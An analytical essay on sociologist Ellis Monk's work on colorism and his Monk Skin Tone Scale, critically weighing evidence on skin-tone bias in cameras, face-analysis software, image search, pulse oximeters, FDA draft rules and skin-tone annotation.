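# Ellis Monk on Colorism, Representation and Inclusive Technology

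## Who Ellis Monk is and why he wants skin tone measured as well as race

Ellis Monk is a sociologist at Harvard University who studies colorism, unequal treatment based on how light or dark a person's skin is, both within and between racial groups. Outside sociology he is known mainly for the Monk Skin Tone (MST) Scale, an openly licensed chart of ten shades for classifying skin tone by eye. Google publicly adopted the scale in May 2022. Since then Monk has argued in interviews and talks that researchers and engineers should record skin tone as well as race, that products tested mostly on light skin fail people with dark skin, and that companies should check their products for this problem.

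Monk's interest in skin tone predates his work with technology companies. In his Berkeley dissertation, *Color, Bodily Capital, and Ethnoracial Division in the U.S. and Brazil* (2013), he drew on national surveys and 100 long interviews, 50 in each country. He argued that skin tone divides Black Americans as sharply as it divides Brazilians, although scholars had usually treated Brazil as a society of many shades and the United States as one of two races. He taught at the University of Chicago before moving to Harvard, and the notice for his talk *Colorism and Skin Tone* also lists him as a visiting faculty researcher at Google, working on skin tone and machine learning. The same notice mentions a $2.5 million award from the US National Institutes of Health for research on skin tone, health disparities and pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passed through the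 skin. The Google post is relevant when weighing what Monk says about the scale, because he created it and works with the people who promote it.

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones*, Monk's wife became pregnant in 2019, the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have, and she urged him to draw up a proper scale of skin tones. A Google team that had contacted Monk was by then looking for an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale, and learned that he had made one. Thomas Fitzpatrick, a Harvard dermatologist, devised the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, all light, and gained two darker ones about ten years later. Technology companies then used it to classify skin tone, although Fitzpatrick had not designed it for that.

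### What a record of race leaves out

Monk's case for measuring skin tone starts from the point that census race and skin tone "are NOT the same characteristic". The quotation comes from *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, slides that Monk presented to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agenda of the FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2024) dates the talk to 2 February 2024.

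In the United States, skin tone cannot be reliably inferred from race because of how Americans have defined Blackness. Under the "one-drop rule", any known African ancestry made a person Black, whatever that person looked like, so the category includes people of very different appearance. Monk has relied for much of his work on the National Survey of American Life, conducted from 2001 to 2003. Its interviewers placed Black respondents in seven categories of skin tone, rating about 42 per cent as medium, 36 per cent as darker and 22 per cent as lighter. Racial groups also overlap in skin tone, since some Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous people have darker skin than some Black people.

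The difference between race and skin colour is easy to miss in everyday English because people use "race" and "colour" as synonyms. Courts sometimes do too. In *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (2021), the fullest short statement of his position, Monk cites a colour discrimination suit against the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The agency successfully argued that colour discrimination could not have occurred because skin colour and race were essentially the same.

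In his 2021 essay, Monk gathers evidence from economics, psychology, criminology and his own field that skin tone matters for income, education and criminal sentencing. Economists found that Black workers with medium and dark skin earned 26.5 and 34.5 per cent less than white workers, respectively, while the gap for light-skinned Black workers was small and statistically insignificant. Other researchers found that Black defendants whom observers judged more stereotypically Black in appearance were more likely to be sentenced to death. Skin tone also matters among other groups. One study found that light-skinned Mexican Americans earned $4,065 a year more than those with medium skin, and Asian Americans with lighter skin are more likely to finish a bachelor's degree. Monk suspects that a weaker version of the pattern exists among white Americans, but says that systematic evidence is still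 missing.

Monk's definition of colorism also covers hair and facial features. He focuses on skin tone partly because the other features tend to vary with it, so some of the effects these studies attribute to skin tone may be due to the face as a whole.

In a blog post for the London School of Economics, *How skin color matters for the physical and mental health* (2015), Monk reported that darker-skinned Black Americans perceive more everyday discrimination, and that people who perceive more of it have worse health. But Black Americans with medium skin had better mental health than those with the lightest or darkest skin, and both of those groups reported more discrimination over skin colour from other Black people. An average for all Black Americans comes mostly from the large middle group, so a researcher who had only the average would miss these problems among the lightest and darkest.

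Monk concludes that anyone who records race alone will overlook a separate inequality by skin tone. His clearest example comes from *The color of punishment* (2018), a study of arrest and imprisonment based on the National Survey of American Life. Once he allowed for education, income and similar factors, Black and white respondents no longer differed significantly, in the statistical sense, in whether they had ever been incarcerated, so a researcher looking only at race might have reported no disparity beyond what class explains. Among Black respondents alone, each step towards darker skin on a seven-point scale went with 13 per cent higher odds of having been incarcerated, even after a longer list of controls that included drug use and childhood delinquency. Before any controls, about 11 per cent of the lightest-skinned Black respondents had been incarcerated, the same share as among whites,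 compared with roughly 20 per cent at the darker end.

This is good evidence that a two-way comparison can mislead, with some reservations. A statistically insignificant gap is not necessarily zero, and the white respondents in this survey tended to live in neighbourhoods that were around a tenth Black, so they do not represent white Americans in general. Monk also says that such data cannot prove that bias caused the difference. Darker-skinned people might behave differently in ways the survey did not capture, perhaps because of disadvantages they had already faced at school or work.

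The argument for measuring skin tone also applies to pulse oximeters, which read less accurately on darker skin. The health news site STAT interviewed Monk about the devices, and Medical Brief's *Race versus skin tone debate in resolving pulse oximeters' false readings* reprints the interview. It dates from December 2022, since it places an FDA panel on oximeters in the previous month and PSNet's *Pulse oximeters and their inaccuracies will get FDA scrutiny today* (2022) puts that meeting on 1 November. The panel had talked largely about race. Researchers had also used race, because medical records include it but not skin tone. But melanin, the pigment in skin, interferes with the light from the device, and race is only a rough guide to how much melanin a patient has.

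Independent work suggests the same. RT Magazine reported that Patwari and colleagues tried to correct oximeter readings by subtracting a fixed amount for Black patients, but no fixed amount let the device detect low oxygen as well in Black patients as in white ones. This may be because Black patients' skin tones vary too much for a single correction, or because the errors vary for reasons unrelated to skin. The large data sets cannot be used to tell which explanation is right because, as Patwari pointed out, they contain no measure of skin colour.

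### How far the education figures go

In his 2024 talk, Monk compared two gaps in education among people aged 25 to 44. White Americans had 10.2 months more education on average than Black Americans. Among Black Americans, the lightest-skinned had 15.4 months more than the darkest-skinned.

In the 2021 essay, Monk takes the Black-white gap from the 2005 National Health Interview Survey and the light-dark gap from the National Survey of American Life. He credits the comparison to his article *The Cost of Color* (2015), which is mainly about discrimination and health. His earlier article *Skin tone stratification among black Americans, 2001-2003* (2014) used the National Survey of American Life to show that skin tone is associated with education, household income, occupation and spouse's education. In the essay, he cautiously concludes that there "appears to be" as much educational inequality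 within the Black population, from light to dark, as between Black and white Americans as a whole.

Even so, the two figures compare different things. The 10.2 months is the gap between two averages, each covering everybody in the group. The 15.4 months is the gap between the two ends of a range, and most people are nowhere near the ends. The figures also come from different surveys, taken up to four years apart, but that probably matters less. Interviewers for the National Survey of American Life rated only 2.7 per cent of Black respondents very dark and 2.5 per cent very light. If the 15.4 months is the gap between those two categories, it describes about one Black American in twenty. Monk's dissertation used 3,133 respondents from the survey, so each category would include about 80 people of all ages, and fewer aged 25 to 44.

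As a rough calculation, if schooling fell evenly across the seven categories, by about 2.6 months a step, respondents rated lighter than medium would average about eight months more schooling than those rated darker than medium. That is a serious gap, but it is smaller than 10.2 months, and it leaves out the two-fifths of respondents in the middle. So the slide supports the claim that the Black-white average conceals differences of a similar size. It gives no good reason to think that skin tone matters more than race for schooling, though an audience might well conclude that from seeing a taller bar next to a shorter one.

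Family background accounts for part of the gap in schooling. In the dissertation, the raw difference between the lightest and darkest respondents was over a year. After Monk controlled for age, sex, marriage, region, rural residence and the mother's education, what remained was, by his description, over half a school year. His coefficient of 0.119 years per step on a five-point scale gives slightly less, about 0.48 years across the four steps.

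Controlling for the mother's education shrinks the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned Black Americans, but it also removes part of the effect of earlier colorism, so the smaller figure is not obviously the better one. Slave owners favoured lighter-skinned people, many of them the children of white men's sexual violence, and these people had a better chance of learning to read or learning a trade. Their descendants inherited some of this advantage and often the lighter skin as well. To indicate how closely the two are linked, Monk compares two surveys that used the same skin tone scale. Light-skinned people made up 18 per cent of Black respondents in a survey of very disadvantaged families, but close to 45 per cent in a survey of college freshmen, which drew on better-off minority families. The raw gap is the better measure of how unequal Black Americans are by skin tone today. The adjusted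 gap is a closer estimate of how much teachers, schools and employers now add to that inequality, though neither gap isolates discrimination.

Gullickson (2005), in *The Significance of Color Declines*, disputes that the inequality has lasted. He objected that earlier studies had looked at change from one period to the next, so he re-examined their survey evidence by generation. By Monk's account, he found no relation between skin colour and education among Black Americans born after 1953. Monk replies, following the economist Arthur Goldsmith and colleagues, that only fifteen light-skinned respondents were left by the third wave of one survey. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to some extent to any figure, Monk's included, that depends on the small numbers at the ends of the scale. Newer data do support Monk. The survey of 2001 to 2003 included many people who grew up after the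 civil rights era, and it still found a link between skin colour and education, for men as well as women.

His study of punishment allows a fairer comparison of race and skin tone than the slide does, because it takes both gaps from one survey rather than two. Among Black men, the predicted probability of ever having been arrested rose from 36 per cent for the lightest-skinned to 66 per cent for the darkest. The gap between Black and white men was 15 percentage points. Monk calls this ten points smaller than the gap by skin tone, which does not match his other figures, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The gap by skin tone is still large, but it compares the two ends of a range, while the racial gap compares two averages. Monk also used fuller controls for Black respondents than he did across race.

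### The memory of race science

Scientists have graded human skin for bad reasons before. *How Calipers and Color Wheels Helped Invent the Idea of Race* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Harvard exhibition of the instruments they used. One was the von Luschan scale, a chart of 36 numbered colour tiles that an Austrian anthropologist devised in the early twentieth century to classify race. The eugenicist Charles Davenport used another, a set of painted spinning tops made to teach children about colour, to assign numbers to the skin of people with mixed ancestry. The exhibition's curator, the historian of science Evelynn Hammonds, says such researchers "were producing race", not merely recording existing differences. In her view, they exaggerated small differences, ignored evidence that did not suit them, and used the results to justify the social order.

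A critic could object to Monk that a row of ten shades from light to dark is a shorter von Luschan chart. Once hospitals and companies record a number for everyone's skin, people may start to treat the numbers as natural categories, and somebody will look for differences in ability or character between the groups.

Monk's own theory contains a reasonable reply. He takes skin colour as a sign of how other people are likely to treat a person, whereas Von Luschan and Davenport took it as a sign of what that person was. He calls skin tone a form of "bodily capital", a physical trait that brings honour or dishonour, and insists that its value depends on the time and place. On this view, the number describes a society's habits at least as much as anyone's body. Leaving skin tone out of the records would not end discrimination by skin tone, but it would make that discrimination harder to prove,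 as the tax agency's successful defence suggests.

A sceptic could fairly object to relying too heavily on that reply, because someone who creates a scale does not control how others use it. Monk's own wording also sometimes blurs the distinction between skin tone and race. In the 2015 post he wrote that skin colour can be used "to measure perceptions of 'race' along a continuum". A reader who overlooks the word "perceptions" will take this to mean that a colour chart measures race. The practical safeguard is to record skin tone for a stated purpose, such as checking whether a device works, and to say each time what the number stands for.

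In *Evaluating the Acceptability and Reliability of an Interviewer-Administered Skin Color Scale*, Thompson-Colón, Godreau and Fussell (2026) tested whether people in Puerto Rico mind being asked about their skin color. While preparing a large household survey, they held cognitive interviews, in which people talk through how they understand a question, with 21 adults. Interviewers rated each person's skin on a ten-point scale, and participants rated themselves. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement. Participants understood the task and generally did not find it offensive or inappropriate, though some connected it with wider experiences of racial classification.

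That is encouraging for anyone who wants to add such a question to a survey. But the study was small, took place in one location, and used the Yadon-Ostfeld scale rather than Monk's. It also doesn't resolve Hammonds's concern, because people can be willing to answer a question even if others later misuse their answers.

### Alongside race or instead of it

Monk wants skin tone measured as well as race, though some of his wording is easy to mistake for a proposal to stop recording race. He writes of using skin colour "instead of the coarse dichotomy" of census categories, and in the STAT interview he treats race as the wrong variable for research on oximeters. He would be right about that if the only question were how much light gets through a finger, because a good measure of pigmentation could then replace race.

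Monk wants studies of inequality to measure both race and skin tone. In his dissertation he describes inequality between Black and white Americans and inequality among Black Americans by skin tone, and a researcher needs both variables to see how the two combine. According to the 2021 essay, racism can affect a person of any colour. A light-skinned Black American may still live with the effects of segregation or of their family's exclusion from owning property, which skin tone alone would not reveal.

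The best evidence for measuring both skin tone and race comes from Brazil, where Monk found that skin tone often predicted a person's social position better than the census category they chose for themselves. The exception was household income, which the chosen category predicted better. Monk thinks this is because Brazilians consider their economic standing when they choose a category. He could not have noticed this if he had replaced the census question with a colour chart.

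There is a similar reason for caution in medicine. Monk told the FDA's advisers that different measures of skin tone may pick up different causes of oximeter error, and he listed social influences on health as one possible cause. The panel took a similar position. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2024), the panel agreed with a plan to use the MST Scale in tests of new oximeters, with participants covering at least shades 2 to 9. It also supported measuring pigmentation with an instrument, and said manufacturers should still consider race and ethnicity when choosing whom to test.

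## How cameras, sensors and search engines fail darker-skinned people

Monk uses the phrase "color-blind technology" for products whose makers never checked how they work on different skin tones. In *Meet the Monk Skin Tone Scale* (2024), an interview on the website of Medtronic, which makes pulse oximeters, he gives the examples of taps that do not turn on for dark hands and self-driving cars that have trouble detecting darker-skinned pedestrians. He blames both on developers who tested on too narrow a range of skin tones. But these failures have different causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

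### Cameras and taps

The oldest example in the slides Monk showed the FDA's advisers is a Shirley card from 1978. These cards were reference portraits, usually of a white woman. Photo laboratory technicians adjusted a printer until her skin looked right, then printed everyone else's pictures with the same settings, so dark faces could lose detail or come out the wrong colour. Kodak later improved its film. The media scholar Lorna Roth attributes this partly to complaints from makers of chocolate and wooden furniture that the film could not distinguish dark browns.

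According to Euronews' *Google unveils a new 10-shade skin tone scale*, a Reuters report from May 2022, cameras had missed Monk's face and misrepresented his skin tone, which he found dehumanising. Wrong skin tone comes from exposure or colour processing and a missed face from detection software, but a badly exposed picture also gives that software less information. Monk's slides include a research summary from the US Department of Homeland Security, which lists a test by Cook and colleagues of eleven commercial face recognition systems. With some cameras, people whose skin reflected less light got lower similarity scores, which are used to decide whether two pictures show the same person. A better camera may therefore remove part of the problem without retraining the software.

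An automatic tap sends out light, usually infrared, and opens the valve when enough bounces back. Dark skin absorbs more light, so a dark hand may reflect too little to open the valve, and a manufacturer who set the threshold using light-skinned hands would not notice. This explanation is plausible, but Monk gives no failure rates, and public discussion of the problem relies mostly on personal accounts and videos. Melanin also absorbs less infrared than visible light, so skin tones should differ less to an infrared sensor than they do to the eye. A dirty lens or a badly set threshold could also make a tap fail for people of any skin tone.

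### Face recognition and self-driving cars

Vision software learns from labelled photographs. If few of the people in them have dark skin, the software has fewer examples of dark-skinned people to learn from. If the test photographs also include few dark-skinned people, the developers see a good average score and do not notice that the software performs worse on this group.

The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They took 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe, sorted the faces by Fitzpatrick type, and ran three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had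 since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, so much of the fault was evidently fixable once it had been measured.

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender, though people often cite it as a study of face recognition, which involves telling whether two photographs show the same person. It is unclear how far skin tone itself caused the errors. The Homeland Security summary in Monk's slides lists a study by Muthukumar and colleagues, who digitally changed the skin tone in photographs and found that skin tone did not explain the gap in gender classification. They suspected facial features and makeup instead. The summary also lists work by Krishnapriya and colleagues, who found that errors in recognising Black people's faces were not associated with their Fitzpatrick type.

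A company still has reason to test its product by skin tone, because it needs to know when the product fails darker-skinned women. But given these two studies, it should not assume that pigment is the reason. Better camera exposure will not help if the software has learned too little about the shapes of some people's faces. Sorting faces by lightness alone may also hide errors related to hue, which researchers at Sony have studied.

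The evidence on self-driving cars is weaker than the press coverage suggests. Monk showed the FDA's advisers a 2021 headline, "Autonomous Cars Can't Recognize Pedestrians With Darker Skin Tones". Such headlines stem from a 2019 paper by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, who tested standard detection models on street photographs. On average, the models were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with the three darker Fitzpatrick skin types than for those with the three lighter ones. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap.

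A five-point difference would matter in a safety system, but "can't recognize" is wrong. The researchers used academic models and public data, not the software from any car. A real car's cameras also capture a pedestrian in many frames, and the car often has radar, which does not register skin colour. The article also claims that darker-skinned people are more at risk of being hit, but the study did not look at accidents. Vision models have also changed so much since 2019 that neither this study nor *Gender Shades* is a good guide to a car or phone on sale in 2026.

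### Image search

Monk's best-known example from image search is the query "cute babies". He told Simon, in *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, a Harvard article, that most search engines used to return "a bunch of white, blonde, blue-eyed babies". This can happen without an engineer writing a rule that prefers white babies, because a search engine that relies on captions, links and clicks tends to repeat preferences already present in web pages and among users.

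Monk's remedy is for the search engine to tag pictures by skin tone, so that engineers can see the mix of tones in its results and change that mix. Euronews reported that by May 2022, Google's results for "cute babies" showed varying skin tones, and users could filter beauty searches such as "bridal makeup looks" by Monk's shades. Tulsee Doshi, then head of product for Google's responsible AI team, warned that problems could still arise if a company had too little data on some shades, or if lighting and personal perception biased the labels.

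Image search results are harder to judge than an automatic tap, because a search for "cute babies" has no single correct answer. Engineers could aim for the mix of babies in the user's country, the mix in the world, or an even spread across the ten shades of the Monk Skin Tone Scale. A page of only white babies meets none of these goals, but somebody still has to choose between them. Varied results can also be wrong, as Google later found with Gemini's image generator. Monk's example comes from memory rather than a count of search results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how widespread it was.

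### How a pulse oximeter hides low oxygen

The pulse oximeter is Monk's strongest example. The device shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood that does not. Each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, and the device measures how much each kind of light dims. It then calculates a ratio:

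R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A table based on tests with volunteers converts R into a percentage of oxygen saturation. A lower R means more oxygen.

Melanin does not pulse, so in principle its effect cancels when a pulse oximeter divides the pulsing light by the steady light, but in practice it may not cancel completely. According to HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones*, melanin absorbs and scatters light, which can weaken the signal or alter the ratio. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, a review of light-based sensors, suggests that melanin's greater absorption of red light may make the device overestimate oxygen. It adds that researchers still need to measure the size of this effect, and that poor blood flow and movement probably make errors worse.

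An oxygen reading that is too low may lead to an unnecessary check, but one that is too high can reassure a doctor whose patient needs oxygen. Monk's example, as Simon reports it, is a reading of 95 per cent, which looks healthy, when the true value is 89, which is dangerously low. That six-point error is larger than the average overestimate he cites from a 2020 study, roughly three to four points, which would turn a true 89 into about 92 or 93. Still, the study found that serious errors were more common among Black patients. Undark reported that the devices missed three times as many cases of low oxygen in Black patients as in white ones.

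Errors of six points can occur even on devices that meet the FDA's accuracy limit. The FDA limits a device's ARMS, the square root of its average squared error, to 3 points. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a device only just meets the limit. If it has no bias, about 2 per cent of its readings will be at least six points too high. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, with the same ARMS, the share rises to about 4 per cent. Monk's case would therefore be uncommon on such a device, but a small bias makes it nearly twice as likely.

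ARMS is also poor at revealing bias. If a device's readings scatter by 2 points on everyone and are also 2 points too high, on average, on dark skin, its ARMS is 2.0 for light-skinned people and 2.8 for dark-skinned people. It would pass even if the manufacturer tested only dark-skinned people. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of five fingertip devices tested on critically ill adults in England, found that ARMS was insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter for patients. In an editorial quoted by BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026), other researchers advised doctors to keep using oximeters but to interpret readings from darker-skinned patients with caution.

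Oximeters can read too low as well as too high. In a hospital study described by the American College of Cardiology (2025), researchers graded patients' skin tone with the Monk scale and an instrument. The oximeter readings were too low on average, but 20 per cent were too high.

The errors may also affect diagnosis. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), investigators at Mass General Brigham found that scoring sleep studies by oxygen level detected about 20 per cent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. The study compared participants by race, so it does not show how much of the difference melanin caused.

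### One device in 34

Monk co-wrote what Simon calls the largest independent study of pulse oximeters ever conducted. It covered 34 devices and 155 participants, and its 30,174 paired samples each matched an oximeter reading with a blood measurement. In the preprint, *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), the researchers describe how they lowered the oxygen levels of healthy adults under controlled conditions and compared the devices against four sets of criteria. With 24 participants per device, the results were:

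| Criteria | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| International (ISO) standard of 2017: ARMS of 4 or less | 28 |
| FDA guidance of 2013: ARMS of 3 or less | 22 |
| Expected ISO standard: accuracy, plus a limit on differences by skin pigment | 21 |
| Expected FDA criteria | 1 |

Simon overstates the study's findings in writing that it "proved the devices were faulty". Only eleven of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin, relative to the true value. Eighteen could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included, and more devices passed when the groups had more than 24 participants.

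Small groups probably explain part of the low pass rate. The FDA's draft requires statistical confidence that a device is within the limits, which is hard to reach with few people. It therefore recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 paired samples per device, while this study collected an average of about 890 paired samples. A device that failed might have been inaccurate, or there might have been too little data to show that it was accurate.

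Cheap fingertip devices may be worse than the group as a whole. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, an earlier study that Monk also co-wrote, nine of eleven popular models performed worse on people with the darkest skin than on those with the lightest. The two studies used different measures, so the proportions are not directly comparable. Accurate readings are possible on dark skin, but both studies suggest that they depend heavily on the choice of device.

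### The FDA's draft rules

Under the older rule, as Monk summarised it for the FDA's advisers, manufacturers had to include two darkly pigmented people in the test group or make them 15 per cent of it. On his slide, Monk asked, "Who is 'darkly-pigmented'?" Sleep Review reported an analysis of the summaries that the FDA issues when it clears a device. Only 25 per cent of those issued since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 per cent before the 2013 guidance. A manufacturer could have tested diverse skin without mentioning it in the summary, so these figures are better evidence of what was reported than of what was tested.

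FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025, is much more specific. Manufacturers would sort participants into three groups on the Monk scale, shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, with at least a quarter of participants in each. They would also measure skin with an instrument and calculate the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

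In the CIELAB colour space, L* is lightness and b* runs from blue to yellow. A lower angle means darker skin. At least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or below, so a manufacturer could not fill that group with people who barely qualify.

ARMS would still have to be under 3 points. The average error would also have to differ by less than 1.5 points between any two groups when true oxygen is above 85 per cent, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 per cent. Similar limits would apply across a 100-point change in ITA. These limits would stop a manufacturer from hiding a bias against one group in an average for everyone, which ARMS alone allows. Simon describes Monk as a co-author of the draft. Its title page lists no authors, but the FDA cites two papers that he co-wrote.

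The draft was still not final in autumn 2026. The FDA's page on the devices, *Pulse Oximeters*, lists no final version, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October. The final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement. As Undark pointed out, it also would not cover oximeters sold as wellness or sports products, although people may use these at home to decide whether to see a doctor.

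The manufacturers' trade group MDMA objected to the draft. RAPS, which reports on medical regulation, quoted it as saying that many of the recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale and that the FDA should withdraw them and work through the international standard instead. Manufacturers have an interest in cheaper tests, but some researchers who want fairer oximeters also have reservations. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues called the update a great step forward that could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. The 34-device study supports their call for refinement, because the expected ISO and FDA criteria gave very different results for the same devices.

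### The claim that the scale saves lives

Simon writes that a two-dollar badge printed with the Monk scale "is saving lives in hospitals around the world". The main evidence is a 2026 study at a 900-bed trauma hospital in Los Angeles, where the badge reportedly cut pressure injuries such as bedsores by 94 per cent, though nurses also received 15 minutes of training.

AONL's *Study*, a summary for nurse leaders, reports that among 55,658 patients graded on the Monk scale, medium-dark skin was associated with up to four times the risk of more severe pressure injuries. *Skin Assessment Strategies for Identification of Pressure Injuries in Dark-Skin-Tone Patients* (Mbuzi, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten studies, concluded that looking at and touching the skin is unreliable for spotting early injuries on darker skin, and that heat cameras and moisture sensors did better. A colour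 badge could remind nurses which patients need a closer look, though it cannot detect an injury.

The 94 per cent figure does not show that the badge caused the drop in injuries. Simon mentions no comparison group or other changes at the hospital, and does not give the number of injuries. A tool that helps nurses notice injuries might raise the recorded number at first. A badge that mainly helps darker-skinned patients could cut the hospital's total by 94 per cent only if those patients had suffered nearly all the injuries.

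Hospitals have achieved similar reductions in pressure injuries in other ways. AHRQ's *University of Missouri Health Care Decreases Pressure Injuries* describes a 92 per cent drop in reportable injuries after a hospital adopted a general prevention toolkit. That hospital started with more injuries than expected, and an unusually high rate often falls somewhat without any intervention.

Ascension (2026), a US hospital group, reported more relevant figures. After it introduced skin tone assessments, pressure injuries fell by 38 per cent and no gap in severe injuries remained between light- and dark-skinned patients. The closed gap is better evidence for the assessments than the overall fall, because a general improvement in care could reduce injuries without helping darker-skinned patients more. But Ascension did not compare itself with other hospitals or say how many severe injuries each group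 had. If there were few, the gap could have closed by chance.

The other claim concerns jaundice in newborns, which is hard to see on dark skin and can cause brain damage or death. Simon reports that health workers in western Kenya have used a nine-dollar colour chart called the bili-ruler since January 2025, and that none of the 930 infants they screened has died of jaundice. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in 310. If one infant in 1,000 would normally die of jaundice, there would be a 39 per cent chance of no deaths in a group this size even without the chart.

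It is also unclear how much of any benefit would be due to Monk's scale. Lee and colleagues had tested a tool called the Bili-ruler on newborns in Bangladesh by 2019, three years before Google released the scale. Health workers are now due to screen 5,400 infants in five countries with the ruler. If they also measure the infants' blood levels of bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, they can find out whether the ruler works equally well on all skin tones. Finding out whether it saves lives would require comparing these infants with similar ones not screened with it.

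## How Monk thinks skin tone should be measured, and who disagrees

The oximeter rules, the hospital badges and the checks on image search all depend on somebody deciding which shade a person is. Monk thinks a scale must be consistent, so that a person gets the same shade from different raters and on different days. People must also be able to find themselves in it. In Google's *A closer look at the research* (2022), a post released with his scale, he said that measuring skin tone was partly about "giving people something they can see themselves in". These requirements conflict, because a longer scale offers most people a closer match but is harder to use.

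### Why ten shades

Monk stopped at ten points because he thinks people get worse at picking out the same tones repeatedly once a scale has more than 10 or 12, as he told James Vincent for The Verge's *Google is using a new way to measure skin tones* (2022). In 2026 he told Simon that ten was "pretty much the breaking point".

The evidence on agreement doesn't show a sharp break there. In Brazil, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had annotators apply Monk's scale to photographs of faces for *Skin Tone in the Wild*. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same shade only 38.8 per cent of the time. Earlier dermatology studies cited in that paper found agreement below 40 per cent on scales with just six to eight tones. These studies used different pictures and raters, so the comparison is loose, but cutting Monk's scale to six or eight shades would apparently not have increased exact agreement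 much.

Monk based the colours in his scale on his fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, skin reflectance values from software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet light and skin tone. He wanted a wider range than the Fitzpatrick scale, whose colours he thinks are too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned people. The National Social Life, Health, and Aging Project, a US survey of older people, adopted his scale in 2021.

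It is less clear how he got from these sources to ten exact colours. In *Monastic Color Reproduction*, a study of how to print the scale, Cheng (2024) could not tell whether the values came from measuring people's skin with an instrument. The steps between the shades are also very uneven. In the CIELAB colour space, distance approximates how different two colours look. Shades 1 and 2 are only 2.7 units apart, close to the smallest difference most people can see, while shades 5 and 6 are 23.4 apart. Shade 3 is slightly lighter than shade 2, although the scale is meant to run from light to dark.

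Google defends the uneven spacing by arguing that evenly spaced colours would be mathematically simple but would ignore how colorism has affected different communities. That could justify extra shades where an older scale had too few, but not why two of the ten are nearly identical, or why those two are at the light end. Uneven steps also make disagreements hard to interpret, because confusing shades 1 and 2 hardly matters, while confusing 5 and 6 is a large error. Most studies of the scale treat both mistakes alike, because they count any answer within one shade as close enough.

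When the scale is used on a real person, the result also depends on the printer. Users of Monk's card punch a hole in each colour, hold the card over the skin and look for the closest match. Cheng found that a home inkjet printer with glossy paper could reproduce the colours accurately, but only with careful calibration. The scale also comes as shaded spheres, which Monk recommends on the card as more like real skin. Cheng thinks the spheres may confuse people. The sphere for shade 1 contains more than a thousand colours, some of which match flat shades as dark as 6.

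### Whether people see themselves in it

Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, tested the second demand by asking 2,214 people in the United States how well three scales represented them: the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, Monk's ten shades and the 40-shade palette of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's cosmetics brand. The figure of 2,214 comes from the published paper; Reuters had reported about 3,000 participants when Google launched Monk's scale.

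Participants found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than Monk's scale and the Fenty palette, especially if they had darker skin, were people of colour or were women. Monk's scale and the Fenty palette did not differ significantly, so Monk could claim to have matched a much longer scale while keeping his own short enough for annotators.

The same result casts doubt on whether feeling represented is a good test of accuracy. With 40 shades to choose from, most people should find one closer to their own skin than they could among ten, yet they did not feel noticeably better represented. They may have been judging whether the range included people like them rather than how closely any one shade matched. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the two scales are equally good. The survey covered only Americans, while companies and hospitals use Monk's scale in many countries.

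Representation still matters when people rate their own skin tone, because someone who sees nothing like their own skin on a chart has to guess and may choose differently the next time. But a survey about feelings cannot show how often that happens, so researchers have to compare people's choices with other people's or with an instrument's readings.

### How far annotators agree

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) made the first kind of comparison. Monk was a co-author, and most of the team worked at Google. They took 1,515 photographs of 19 people, who together covered all ten shades, in good and bad lighting. Monk approved a shade for each person, which the team treated as the correct answer.

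The researchers first had ten professional photographers rate skin tone, five in India and five in the United States. They had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot study dermatologists tended to estimate the skin tone under people's clothes, which suits clinical work but not research on how people look to others. The Indian photographers' median rating was within one shade of Monk's for 88.9 per cent of the people they rated, and the American photographers' for 83.4 per cent. The two groups clearly differed on one person, for whom the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for only three images, which could be chance.

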